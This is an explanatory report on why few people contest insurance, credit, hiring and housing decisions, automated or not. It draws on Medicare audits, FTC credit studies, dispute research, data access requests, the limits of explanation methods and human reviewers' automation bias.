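The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the authorisation denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for care that met Medicare's rules. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

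Some of the refusals counted in the 13.3% may have been lawful. Many came from the insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and federal guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to determine whether insurers were allowed to apply them. A later federal rule, covering 2024 onwards, prohibits authorisation requirements stricter than traditional Medicare's, so the rate may be different now.

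The auditors asked for the files about three months after the denials. By then insurers had reversed some of the wrong denials, equal to 2.8% of all authorisation denials. The rest, equal to 10.5% of all authorisation denials and nearly four-fifths of the wrong ones, still stood. Insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that a patient or provider appealed, so nobody had appealed the ones that still stood.

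This allows a rough estimate of the error rate among unappealed denials, which appeal data can't supply. About 92.5% of Medicare Advantage denials went unappealed in 2019. If the 10.5% all fell within that group, about 11% of unappealed denials were wrong, while insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials. The two sources don't cover exactly the same denials, but that mismatch is far too small to explain the difference. The common inference overstates the error rate several times over, but most of the patients whom insurers wrongly refused still got no correction.

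The audit also suggests that many reversals did not correct errors. KFF's figures show that insurers reversed at least 6% of all authorisation denials on appeal in 2019, about twice the 2.8% that the auditors judged wrong and that insurers reversed. Part of the gap exists because some appeals took longer than three months, and new documents probably explain some of the rest. But an appeal with new documents can still correct a real error. One cancer patient waited five weeks for a CT scan while the doctor appealed and sent more information, though the auditors' panel found that the original request had been sufficient.

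The audit doesn't report how much of each decision was made by software. Insurers' clinical staff reviewed the authorisation requests. For payments, the auditors estimated an error rate of 18.1% (interval 11.7% to 26.8%). Most of those errors came from staff overlooking something or from faulty programming. One insurer's system was supposed to send claims from providers with several taxpayer numbers to an employee. Instead, it selected the wrong number and refused a $108 physiotherapy bill because the provider appeared to be outside the network. The insurer noticed only when the auditors requested the file, and then reported that the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

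### Errors in credit files

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a similar check on credit files, which lenders' software uses to score applicants like Irena. It measured errors in the data but did not examine loan decisions. For the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), researchers invited randomly selected consumers by post, and 1,001 took part. A researcher helped each participant look for mistakes in their reports from the three national credit agencies, 2,968 reports in all. Participants then disputed any suspected mistake that might affect their score, and FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, recalculated the score.

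| Result | Participants | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had every disputed item changed | 97 | 9.7% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

Of the people who filed a dispute, 79% won at least one change, a success rate close to that of Medicare Advantage appeals. But the study found that only about one in five consumers had errors on file. The people who filed were a self-selected group, so using their success rate to estimate how many consumers had errors would give a figure far too high.

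Only 3.9% of the people invited agreed to take part. The FTC compared them with those who did not respond and expected any bias to be modest, but people who already suspected a mistake had more reason to accept. The study also relied on the credit agencies to confirm errors. If an agency deleted a debt it couldn't verify, the debt counted as an error even if it was real. When an agency rejected a dispute, as happened to 56 people, the item counted as correct even if it was false. Participants mostly looked for mistakes that hurt them, so the study is weak evidence about mistakes in their favour.

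Outside the study, few people dispute their credit reports. A credit industry press release, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, cites an estimate by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file disputes. That is well below even the 9.7% of study participants whose disputes the agencies accepted in full, so an undisputed file is not necessarily accurate. The industry does have a point that many errors matter little, since three-quarters of the people whose reports changed did not move to a better risk tier. The FTC also notes that only one consumer in 250 saw a score change by more than 100 points.

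### Innocent explanations for low use

Most people who don't challenge a decision may accept it because it was right. In the Medicare audit, auditors judged about 87% of authorisation denials to be right. To test this elsewhere, an independent reviewer has to check a random sample of decisions, both challenged and unchallenged, and compare the error rates of the two groups. If the unchallenged decisions are nearly all right, low use is no cause for alarm. A company's review of its own procedures can't show this. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit UnitedHealth published in November 2026 covered how the insurer develops its medical policies, not how it applies them. HHS OIG plans to review a sample of files on care after hospital stays, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care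 in Medicare Advantage*.

A wrong decision may also cost too little to be worth an appeal. If so, people should appeal more as the stakes rise, and they do. In traditional Medicare, the average stay costs $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rates for these three types of care are 18%, 31% and 36%. But patients and their doctors still don't challenge nearly two-thirds of refusals for long-term care hospitals, even though the stakes are high. Price can also be a poor measure of what a patient loses, as the $112 walker shows. A better test would record what happened to people after the refusal, such as whether they paid, waited or went without.

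In other cases someone fixes the problem without a formal appeal. A clinic resubmits the bill, or the insurer finds its own mistake. This seems common with payments. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 0.5% of payment denials on appeal, but they reversed nearly 4% of those from the audited week within three months, counting only claims that met the rules. Doctors in an insurer's network use a separate dispute process, which probably explains much of the difference. Many payment denials are also not real refusals to pay. The auditors estimated that about 41% fell outside the study, for reasons such as duplicate bills and services the insurer had already paid for in another way.

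To check this explanation, a researcher would follow each patient and service through to the final payment or treatment, instead of counting appeals. The explanation fits authorisations less well, because most of the wrong denials still stood after three months, although some doctors may have got the care approved through a new request.

An appeal right could be working well even when few people use it, if the threat of an appeal keeps decision-makers careful. This is the hardest explanation of low use to test. KFF reports a similar suggestion from HHS OIG, that automatic external review may make Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at each appeal. That helps only the patients who appeal. Other patients would benefit only if the threat improved the first decision, and there is little sign of that. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials appealed rose by half, but insurers still lost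 more than 80% of appeals. If insurers had responded by dropping their weakest denials, they would probably have lost less often, though patients might also have become better at choosing which denials to appeal.

A regulator could produce better evidence by making appeals easier for some plans before others. Auditors could then sample first decisions in both groups to see whether the greater threat of appeal reduced errors. The 13.3% error rate arose with appeal rights already in place, and nobody has measured what it would have been without them.

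## Why do so few people challenge a decision?

In the Medicare audit's sample, neither patients nor their doctors had appealed any of the wrong denials that still stood after three months, even though the patients had a right to the care. Sociologists of law were already studying in the 1970s why people don't pursue such grievances, and much of what they found applies to Irena.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

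*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes three steps from a harm to a complaint. The first is naming, when a person comes to see an experience as an injury. The second is blaming, when she holds someone else responsible and believes something could be done about it. The third is claiming, when she asks the person or organisation she blames for a remedy. If they refuse, offer less or stall, there is a dispute, which a tribunal or court might eventually hear.

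One of their examples is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. They took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. They could claim compensation only once they saw this as a disease and held the employer or the manufacturer responsible for it.

Irena can drop out at any of these steps. If she assumes that she earns too little for the loan, she has no reason to see the bank's refusal as an injury. If she suspects a mistake, she may put it down to a bill she once paid late. And even if she works out that the credit agency is at fault, she may never write to it. In each case, the stranger's debt stays on her file.

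Felstiner and colleagues say that most people drop out early, and they suspect that naming, or recognizing that one has been harmed, matters more than any later decision. This is hard to test because asking people whether they have been harmed can make them notice that they have, so Felstiner and colleagues suggest inspecting documents, such as loan contracts, instead. The FTC did something similar in its study of credit files, where people who had help reviewing their own reports from researchers disputed items far more often than consumers usually do. The participants were volunteers, and the help also made disputing less work, so naming can't explain the whole gap. It probably explains much of it, since most people rarely look at their credit file.

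The later steps are easier to measure. In January 1980, researchers telephoned about 5,000 American households and asked about serious problems in the previous three years, mostly ones worth at least $1,000 (more than $4,000 today). *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) reports how far people pursued these problems. The survey did not record whether a person or a computer had made the decisions involved. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers per 1,000 problems.

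| Step reached | All problems | Government benefits and services | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a problem and blamed someone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made a claim | 718 | 849 | 294 |
| Had a dispute | 449 | 697 | 216 |
| Went to court | 50 | 83 | 8 |

People in the survey who knew they had a serious problem usually complained to whoever they held responsible. The exception was discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing, where fewer than a third made a claim. Miller and Sarat suggest that someone unfairly turned down for a job needs a job more urgently than a remedy, and may not want to work for that employer anyway. Some victims may also blame themselves. These cases are the closest in the survey to rejection by hiring software, and they suggest that rejected applicants would seldom complain even if they knew what the software had done.

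### Complaining without appealing

American patients also complain quite readily, but they rarely use the formal procedure. KFF (2023) interviewed 3,605 insured adults but did not record how automated the insurers' decisions were. Of those who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, 78% did something about it. Just over half contacted the insurer and 45% contacted their doctor, but only one in ten filed a formal appeal. The other 22% took none of the steps KFF listed. In total, 31% of people with a problem gave up on it, including this 22%.

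In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, many of these patients had made a claim but had not filed a formal appeal, which requires a different person to look at the case and can lead to external review. A phone call is often enough, and half of the people with a problem said that their biggest one had been resolved to their satisfaction. Calling works less well when the insurer has refused to pay. According to Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, only 29% of people whose problems included a denied claim were satisfied with how their biggest problem ended, compared with 59% of the others. About 84% of the people with a denied claim took some action, but 15% filed a formal appeal.

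Many patients don't know that they can challenge a decision. KFF asked whether the law lets patients take an insurer's refusal of needed care to a government agency or an outside medical expert. Only 40% said yes, 9% wrongly said no, and 51% were not sure. Three-quarters did not know which agency to contact for help. Hardly anyone with private insurance could name their state's insurance department, and nobody named the Department of Labor, the lead agency for employer plans.

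People don't seem to learn their rights from having a claim denied. Pollitz and colleagues found that 69% of those with a denied claim did not know whether they could appeal, compared with 60% of all insured adults. Federal law has long required private insurers to write statements that patients can understand, yet just over half of the people with denied claims found them difficult. Connecticut now makes insurers put a prominent, plain-language notice on the front page of every denial, telling patients where to get help, and the office that provides the help has since received more cases. So where a notice appears in a letter can matter, although the survey can't show how much.

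In every group except people on Medicare, most said that they were unsure or had no such right. This may be one reason appeals are so much more common in Medicare Advantage than on HealthCare.gov. The evidence is weak, since KFF counted traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage together, and doctors can also file the appeals.

Other surveys give much higher appeal rates. Commonwealth Fund (2026), a health policy foundation's press release on its own survey, reports that about half of people denied coverage appealed. Part of the difference is probably that people count informal challenges as appeals. The foundation's earlier survey asked whether people had tried to challenge a bill "by contacting your provider or insurance company", which could mean a single phone call. Insurers count only formal appeals, and their records include denials that patients never hear about.

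### What an appeal costs

Someone who knows her rights may still decide that using them is too much trouble. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the trouble of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost, which apply just as well to dealing with a bank or an insurer. Learning costs are the effort of finding out whether a right exists, whether it applies and how to use it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of being at someone else's mercy. Moynihan told the journalist Thomhave that red tape is mostly about the rules themselves, whereas burden is about how people experience them. A form that is easy for an accountant can therefore be a large burden for someone recovering from a stroke.

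A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the decision to challenge. If Irena has to borrow from a more expensive lender, she will pay 200 euros more. She thinks a challenge has a 40% chance of success, so it is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 euros to her. It will take five hours, and she values her time at 15 euros an hour, so it costs her 75 euros. She files because the challenge is worth slightly more than it costs. If she thought her chance was below 37.5%, she wouldn't file. At 10%, for example, the challenge would be worth only 20 euros to her.

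Small changes in the procedure reverse the result.

| Change | Value of the challenge | Cost | Does she file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| The refusal doesn't say whom to write to, which adds two hours | 80 | 105 | No |
| A short deadline means taking unpaid leave, at 20 euros an hour | 80 | 100 | No |
| She expects the bank to confirm whatever it decided, and puts her chance at 10% | 20 | 75 | No |
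| The refusal names the debt and links to a reply form, which cuts the work to two hours | 80 | 30 | Yes |

With the last change, she would file even if she thought her chance of success was only 20%. She may also lose the chance to challenge the decision if she learns of the deadline after it has passed. A slow procedure makes success worth less, because she may have signed with the more expensive lender by the time the bank answers.

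She decides based on the chance of success she believes she has, which may be far from the real one. If her real chance is 40% but distrust makes her think it is 10%, she gives up a challenge worth making. The Commonwealth Fund reports that a common reason for not appealing was doubt that an appeal would make a difference. Among people who appealed a refused authorisation, 30% got the recommended care and another 25% got an alternative. People who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, so their doubts may have been justified.

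The reasons people give suggest that many never weigh whether a challenge is worth the effort. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports why insured adults under 65 did not challenge bills that they thought their insurance should have covered. Respondents could give more than one reason. Some 29% said that the amount was too small to be worth the trouble and 25% that they had no time, like the people in the example. But 54% weren't sure that they had the right to challenge the bill, and 25% weren't sure whom to contact. For refusals of care, where the stakes are usually higher, TechTarget reports from the same survey that 45% of those who did not challenge the refusal didn't know their appeal rights, 40% were unsure whom to contact and 23% lacked the time. Not knowing about the right to challenge is therefore a bigger obstacle than deciding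 that a challenge isn't worth the trouble, at least among people who had already noticed something wrong.

Somebody chooses how large most of these burdens are. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Herd and Moynihan argue in a later book that burdens are often deliberate policy, as when American legislators made voter registration complicated to reduce turnout among African Americans. But carelessness can produce the same burden, so a form that takes five hours is not evidence of intent. An organisation that receives few challenges has little reason to find out how long its form takes.

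### What software hides

None of the obstacles so far depends on software. Automation adds some of its own, mostly at the naming and blaming steps.

The first reason is that people may not know a decision was made. Someone who is refused a loan at least gets a message. But suppose software ranks a job applicant 400th and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. The applicant may hear nothing, or get an email saying that the standard of applications was high. If she assumes that a person read her application and preferred someone else, she has no reason to ask for a human review.

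The organisation may not know that its decisions are automated either. In March 2026 the British Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on what it learned about hiring software from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed that their tools only supported decisions by people, but the ICO concluded in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

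The software typically scored each candidate's suitability from written answers, games or interviews, and a hiring manager then chose whom to take forward. In one of the ICO's case studies, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The successful candidates in the same process may have had a proper human assessment. So the people with most reason to challenge the software are those the manager barely looked at, and the employer can say in good faith that a manager was involved.

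In *Key findings*, another chapter of the report, the ICO describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 places. Spending five minutes on each application would take more than 800 hours, and companies buy the software to save that time.

These employers thought the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them, so they had not put the required safeguards in place. The chapter *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer's privacy policy that told candidates only that screening "may be automated". Another employer had an online form for requesting a human review but never pointed candidates to the policy that linked to it. Some referred candidates to the software supplier's privacy information, which makes it harder for candidates to blame the employer, because it suggests that the supplier is responsible for the employer's decision.

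The ICO also asked employers how often rejected candidates queried or contested a decision. Almost all said this was rare, and the ICO says its evidence can't explain why. Poor notice is a plausible reason, but it may not be the only one. Many of the employers had a general procedure for contesting a rejection, and Miller and Sarat's respondents seldom made claims over discrimination in 1980, before employers could have provided a link to an online form. Applicants may instead move on to the next vacancy.

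These findings are limited because the employers volunteered, and the ICO neither audited them nor published a count of challenges. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to volunteer, so practice at other employers may well be worse. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

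Even a candidate who knows that software rejected her sees only her own result. Suppose that a tool rejects 30% of qualified applicants over 50 and 20% of equally qualified younger ones. Of every 100 qualified older applicants, it rejects ten more than it would at the younger applicants' rate. None of the 30 rejected can tell from her own result whether she is one of the extra ten. Seeing the bias requires comparing the two rates, and the employer and the supplier hold those figures. An explanation of an applicant's score may not reveal the bias, since the score might be low for reasons that look sensible in a single case.

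The same problem affects plain faults. In the Medicare audit, the insurer whose system mistakenly refused a $108 physiotherapy bill found that up to 163 other claims might have been affected. It discovered this only because auditors had asked for the file. Each of those claims may have been too small to fight over. If a fault costs 1,000 people 200 euros each, correcting it is worth 200,000 euros, but Irena counts only her own 200 when deciding whether to spend five hours on it. Human officials also repeat their mistakes, but shared software can repeat one across every branch of a bank on the same day.

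People may also be less inclined to doubt a computer. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research on loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. In that research, vulnerable people subject to AI decisions were more likely to accept the system's authority, or to feel indebted, than to be sceptical or feel wronged. That would stop a challenge at the blaming step.

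### Who is least likely to challenge

Karusala and colleagues studied how poor people contest public decisions, before governments hand more of those decisions to software. They interviewed 29 people near Chennai in India, where families from a marginalised tribal community were applying for land deeds, and 15 people near Boston, where the decisions were about subsidised housing. Twenty-six of the 44 were applicants, and the rest were officials, lawyers and charity staff. The public decisions they studied involved no algorithms, so nearly all the obstacles they describe came from people and paperwork. The exception was the software landlords used to screen tenants. A lawyer near Boston was preparing a case against it because it seemed to reject applicants without good reason, for instance when they had housing vouchers.

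Near Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer a certified letter from the housing authority. Some lived in shelters where people did not check the mail regularly, and one official would wait a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to a shelter. One woman had followed up on her application for about a decade when she learned that the authority had taken her off the list, and staff told her to reapply.

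When the authority refused her application for priority, a woman from El Salvador did not want to "stir up trouble" because she was an immigrant and grateful to be in the country. A case manager persuaded her to appeal, and she won. She still did not understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she would not appeal again. Her win was direct evidence that her chance was good, but in the calculation above it did not outweigh the psychological burden.

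Near Chennai the obstacles were more visible. Applicants lost a day's wages to travel to government offices and paid for copies of documents, and officials sometimes asked for bribes or denied having received the application. Women in one village said that they could not speak "well or courageously" to officials as educated people could. Residents of another said that a council leader had pushed them down the list for housing because they had not supported him in an election. Yet these applicants were more willing than the immigrants near Boston to contest decisions, and they usually did so as a group. Fear of retaliation alone evidently doesn't determine whether people challenge a decision. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they probably understate how many people give up, because the researchers found many of the applicants through charities and lawyers who were already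 helping them.

In the Commonwealth Fund's earlier survey, people with low and moderate incomes, people under 50 and Hispanic respondents were the most likely to be unsure of their right to challenge a bill, according to Healthcare Finance News. In KFF's survey, 37% of Hispanic adults found their insurer's statements difficult to understand, compared with 29% of white and 24% of Black adults. Among Hispanic adults who answered in Spanish, the figure was 45%, and about a third said documents were never or only sometimes available in their preferred language. Language seems to explain more of this difficulty than race does, since Black adults reported less of it than white adults.

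College graduates were slightly more likely than insured adults in general to find some aspect of their insurance difficult (58% against 51%). Perhaps they more often have private plans, which people find harder to understand than Medicare or Medicaid.

People who are ill or disabled face more decisions and are less able to challenge them. Two-thirds of adults in fair or poor health had an insurance problem in KFF's survey, compared with 56% of those in better health. Pollitz and colleagues point out that the people who most need to appeal may be too sick to do it well. A case manager near Boston told Karusala and colleagues about clients with cognitive impairments who misunderstand a question at a hearing and say no when they need to say yes.

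The evidence on digital skill is thinner. Karusala and colleagues cite a review that found online complaint systems tended to be opaque, one-way and easier for some people to approach than others. The gap in the ICO's 2024 survey between adults online and those with little digital experience is weak evidence about challenges to decisions, because someone without an email account has no marketing emails to unsubscribe from.

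Most of this evidence is about knowledge and difficulty. The surveys can't show that poorer or disabled people appeal less, because they don't compare people with similar refusals and similar chances of winning. A gap is still plausible. Felstiner and colleagues warned that common remedies such as free courts and simpler procedures could widen inequality, because they help only people who have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it. If richer and better-informed people are more likely to get that far, they will also make most use of a better appeal form.

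## What do people get when they ask for an explanation or a review?

Researchers have only occasionally sent their own requests for an explanation or review to test what people get. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 125 empirical papers on EU data protection law and found that most of the evidence was self-reported or already public.

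### Asking how the software decides

For *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) asked 100 companies and public bodies what automated decisions they made about the person asking, and how. The requests relied on accounts that the researchers and their colleagues already had, mostly with organisations serving customers in Germany, and none followed a refusal. The median reply took 12 days, but 15 organisations took at least four messages to give a final answer.

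| What the reply said about automated processing | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Explained its extent, type, logic and consequences | 18 |
| Mentioned it but left out something important, often the logic | 45 |
| Did not make clear whether there was any | 6 |
| Said there was none | 31 |

Some of the 31 denials are hard to believe. The car-sharing companies DriveNow and WeShare said they used no automated processing, not even cookies, but Wulf and Seizov found cookies on the website of every company in the sample.

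Of the 22 organisations that disclosed automated credit checks, only the online shop MisterSpex came close to providing what most people in an accompanying survey wanted to know. It said that it used logistic regression and that the main data were the customer's address and past payments. SCHUFA said only that it used "modern mathematical statistical procedures". Across the whole sample, 65 replies included none of the requester's personal data. A reply like that would not have shown Irena the stranger's debt.

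The study used a convenience sample. Its requests also predate the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, so credit agencies may answer more fully now. Other people who make requests seem more satisfied than the researchers were. About a tenth of the 835 British adults in the survey had asked an organisation about their data, and seven in ten of those were satisfied, though many of them probably had simpler questions.

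For *The right of access in automated decision-making* (2022), Custers and Heijne of Leiden University surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. They sent no requests themselves. Only ten authorities answered the question of whether companies describe how their algorithms work when people ask. Seven of the ten said that companies generally do not, although the GDPR requires it.

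These are regulators' impressions, based on few cases. Among the authorities that counted complaints about access, only Malta's and Spain's mentioned any about automated decisions, and each mentioned one. In the Spanish case, CaixaBank Payments had refused a man a credit card. The regulator agreed that the company had not told him the logic behind the decision and ordered it to answer in full.

### Asking for the data

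Irena might do better to ask what the agency has on file about her. *Let My Data Go* (2026) reports that earlier studies of GDPR requests to popular websites and businesses found response rates between 55% and 93%. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers tried to send requests to all 543 companies registered in California as data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. They were able to send requests to 454, and the response rate was 57%.

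A response can still be incomplete or unreadable. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, requested the data of two long-standing users from seven large online services, and none of the services met every requirement. One reply from Amazon contained 15,906 files in 212 folders. Amazon's shopping profile of the male user included the words "female" and "shoes". They also compared Amazon's replies from 2018 and 2023. The later reply included 44 files that held data from the earlier period but were missing from the 2018 reply, and a user in 2018 could not have known they were missing.

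Some people struggle even to submit the request. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) reports that the outsourcing company Teleperformance replied to one worker with a new procedure and a broken link, sending the worker back to the form they had already used. The project's requests took from November 2024 to March 2025.

Regulators can enforce people's right to a copy of their personal data, but that right doesn't cover everything that went into a decision. *Case Studies Access Request Complaints*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a bank that wrongly refused to give a customer their data from its credit assessment. But the regulator agreed with the bank that its scoring models were not the customer's personal data, so the customer had no right to a copy of the models.

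### Explaining the system or the refusal

A reply can explain a scoring system accurately and still give an applicant no grounds to contest her own result. Here are two invented replies to Irena about the same refusal.

The first reads: "Your score estimates the risk that you will miss payments. It uses your payment history, current debts and recent credit applications. Unpaid debts lower it most, and the bank refuses applicants who score below 600."

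The second reads: "Your score was 540. Your file includes an unpaid phone bill of 1,900 euros for an account opened in March 2023 at 14 Harbour Street. Without that bill your score would have been 630, and the bank's threshold is 600."

Irena can only take the first reply on trust. The second contains a statement she can disprove, for example by showing that she has never lived on Harbour Street, and she also learns from it that disproving the statement would change the result. The 18 full answers that Wulf and Seizov received were explanations of the first kind, since nobody had been refused anything.

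### Can explanation methods show that a decision was wrong?

Many researchers hoped that automatically generated explanations of individual results would help people contest decisions. Two papers from 2026 argue that the standard methods for generating these explanations mostly can't do this.

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in their data would have produced a different result. In a hypothetical example from Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she needed a ratio below a certain level, she can work out her real ratio and spot the mistake. But the same refusal has many true counterfactual explanations, and one about the size of her deposit would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that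 the bank should simply show her its record and ask whether it is correct.

A company can also choose the explanation that suits it. Irena's bank could truthfully tell her that it would have lent her 2,500 euros, without mentioning the debt. Discrimination is even harder to find through such explanations, because changing an applicant's race or sex alone might not change the decision even if changing both would. Checking every combination of ten such characteristics, each with one alternative value, would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 counterfactuals.

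Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a more general argument. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that an applicant with accurate data *x* will repay, and let *τ* be the lowest probability the lender accepts. The evidence supports approving the loan if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. But the lender doesn't know the true probability and may not have accurate data. It therefore uses a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the data on file, *x̃*, and approves the loan if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*. To show that her refusal was wrong by the lender's own standard, Irena has to show that an error in the model or the data changed the result.

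Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with another ten euros of monthly income. She finds it absurd that two almost identical applicants should get different answers. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two answers is wrong, and the mistake may be the other applicant's approval.

The same problem affects LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's results for slightly altered versions of an application. If, according to the formula, asking for a larger loan would have improved Irena's chances, the model is probably inaccurate for some applications similar to hers. But a corrected model might still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors, which looks for a few facts that almost settle the decision. Since most models make some errors, finding one in similar applications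 is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong.

SHAP divides a result among the factors behind it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that both SHAP and LIME only approximate the model, and that tiny changes in the data can produce very different explanations of the same result. A company could therefore admit that the explanation was wrong and still defend the refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should count instead. The most useful to Irena is proof that the lender's data about her was wrong. If the corrected data would get her the loan, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To show this, she needs to see the data and test corrected values.

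Another reason to review a decision is that models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about one person, because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train them. Suppose 100 such models assess Irena's loan application, and 70 refuse it while 30 approve it. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That is a good reason for someone to look at her case, but not for reversing the refusal, since the figures don't show which group is right.

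The last is evidence that the model did not use. A student flagged for cheating by software might submit earlier drafts of the essay, and Irena might submit a contract for a better-paid job. The lender has no model that can assess this evidence, so a person has to.

Neither paper tested its theoretical arguments on people challenging real decisions. The papers also set different standards. Huang and Grote accept information that shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds for reversing the decision. An explanation could meet the first standard but not the second. A counterfactual showing that an applicant of another race would have got the job points to a problem with the decision itself, whether or not the prediction was accurate.

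### Why organisations disclose so little

Companies that refuse to explain a decision usually cite trade secrecy. Ten of the 21 authorities told Custers and Heijne that companies invoke trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access. The French regulator said that some companies don't explain what harm disclosure would cause. German courts had encouraged these secrecy claims. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring method secret.

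Companies that claim secrecy can also withhold information that isn't secret. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that told a complainant it held no specific scores for them. The court case revealed that the agency had sent companies two scores, both indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency also ignored the court's repeated requests to submit its alleged secrets for review.

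The argument has some merit for a model's exact weights, which a competitor could copy, but very little for Irena's own file, because a list of her debts reveals almost nothing about how the agency calculates scores. MisterSpex evidently thought it could name its method and main inputs without disclosing too much.

Letting people query the model is riskier, because an outsider with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote still want applicants to be able to test their suspicions, such as whether a different personality test result would have got them the job. To reduce the risk, they would limit the number of queries and provide a case worker to help people choose them.

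Organisations also worry that applicants who know how a score works could game it by changing what it measures without becoming any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote accept this, and add that privileged people are usually best placed to do it, which could increase inequality. They don't measure how often it happens. The risk is real in fraud detection, and Lufthansa cited security when it declined to explain its payment checks to Wulf and Seizov. But Irena can't game the system by having a stranger's debt removed. If the debt were hers, she could improve her score by paying it, which is what lenders want. Gaming is a much better reason to withhold details from the first invented reply than from the second.

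Cost is a fairer objection. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training extra models and reading everyone's additional evidence could be expensive, but they question whether an organisation should automate a decision if it can't support people who contest it. Training dozens of models may be too much to expect for a 4,000-euro loan, but it is reasonable to expect the bank to show Irena the data before refusing her, since the bank or the agency already has it.

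### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

If Irena can't get a useful explanation, she can still ask for a human review. In Wulf and Seizov's survey, 96% of people wanted humans to review automated decisions at least in some circumstances. Only 21% thought people should have to complain to get a review, as they do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

A human reviewer may just agree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two experiments. In 1999, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked other instruments less when automation was present. In 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

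A newer experiment suggests that reviewers miss errors mainly because they don't look. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked briefs drafted by an AI, 30% of which contained an error. Reviewers who were told the true rate checked the source at least once in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. Those who were told the rate was 3% didn't check the source in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Whenever reviewers looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. The results don't show how often bank employees miss errors, and the experiment didn't cover the human tendency to overlook rare things.

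It does suggest that what a bank tells its reviewers matters. An employee who hears that the scoring model is 97% accurate has little reason to open Irena's credit file. But that figure covers all applicants, and the model may be wrong far more often about the people who challenge a refusal. In Medicare Advantage, insurers reversed over 80% of appealed denials in 2019. Yet the federal audit of that year's authorisation denials, appealed or not, estimated that only about 13% were for care that met Medicare's rules. Reviewers should know the error rate among challenged decisions, if anyone has measured it.

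Reviewers can also do too much. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded exams mostly started grading the exams themselves and comparing the results. Regrading is far too slow for a whole year group, but a student who contests a grade would want the reviewer to do it.

Better instructions may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that is usually right, and concludes that it is hard to give them meaningful help. None of these experiments involved employees reconsidering a refusal with the applicant's objections in front of them. Those objections might make reviewers more alert by showing them where to look.

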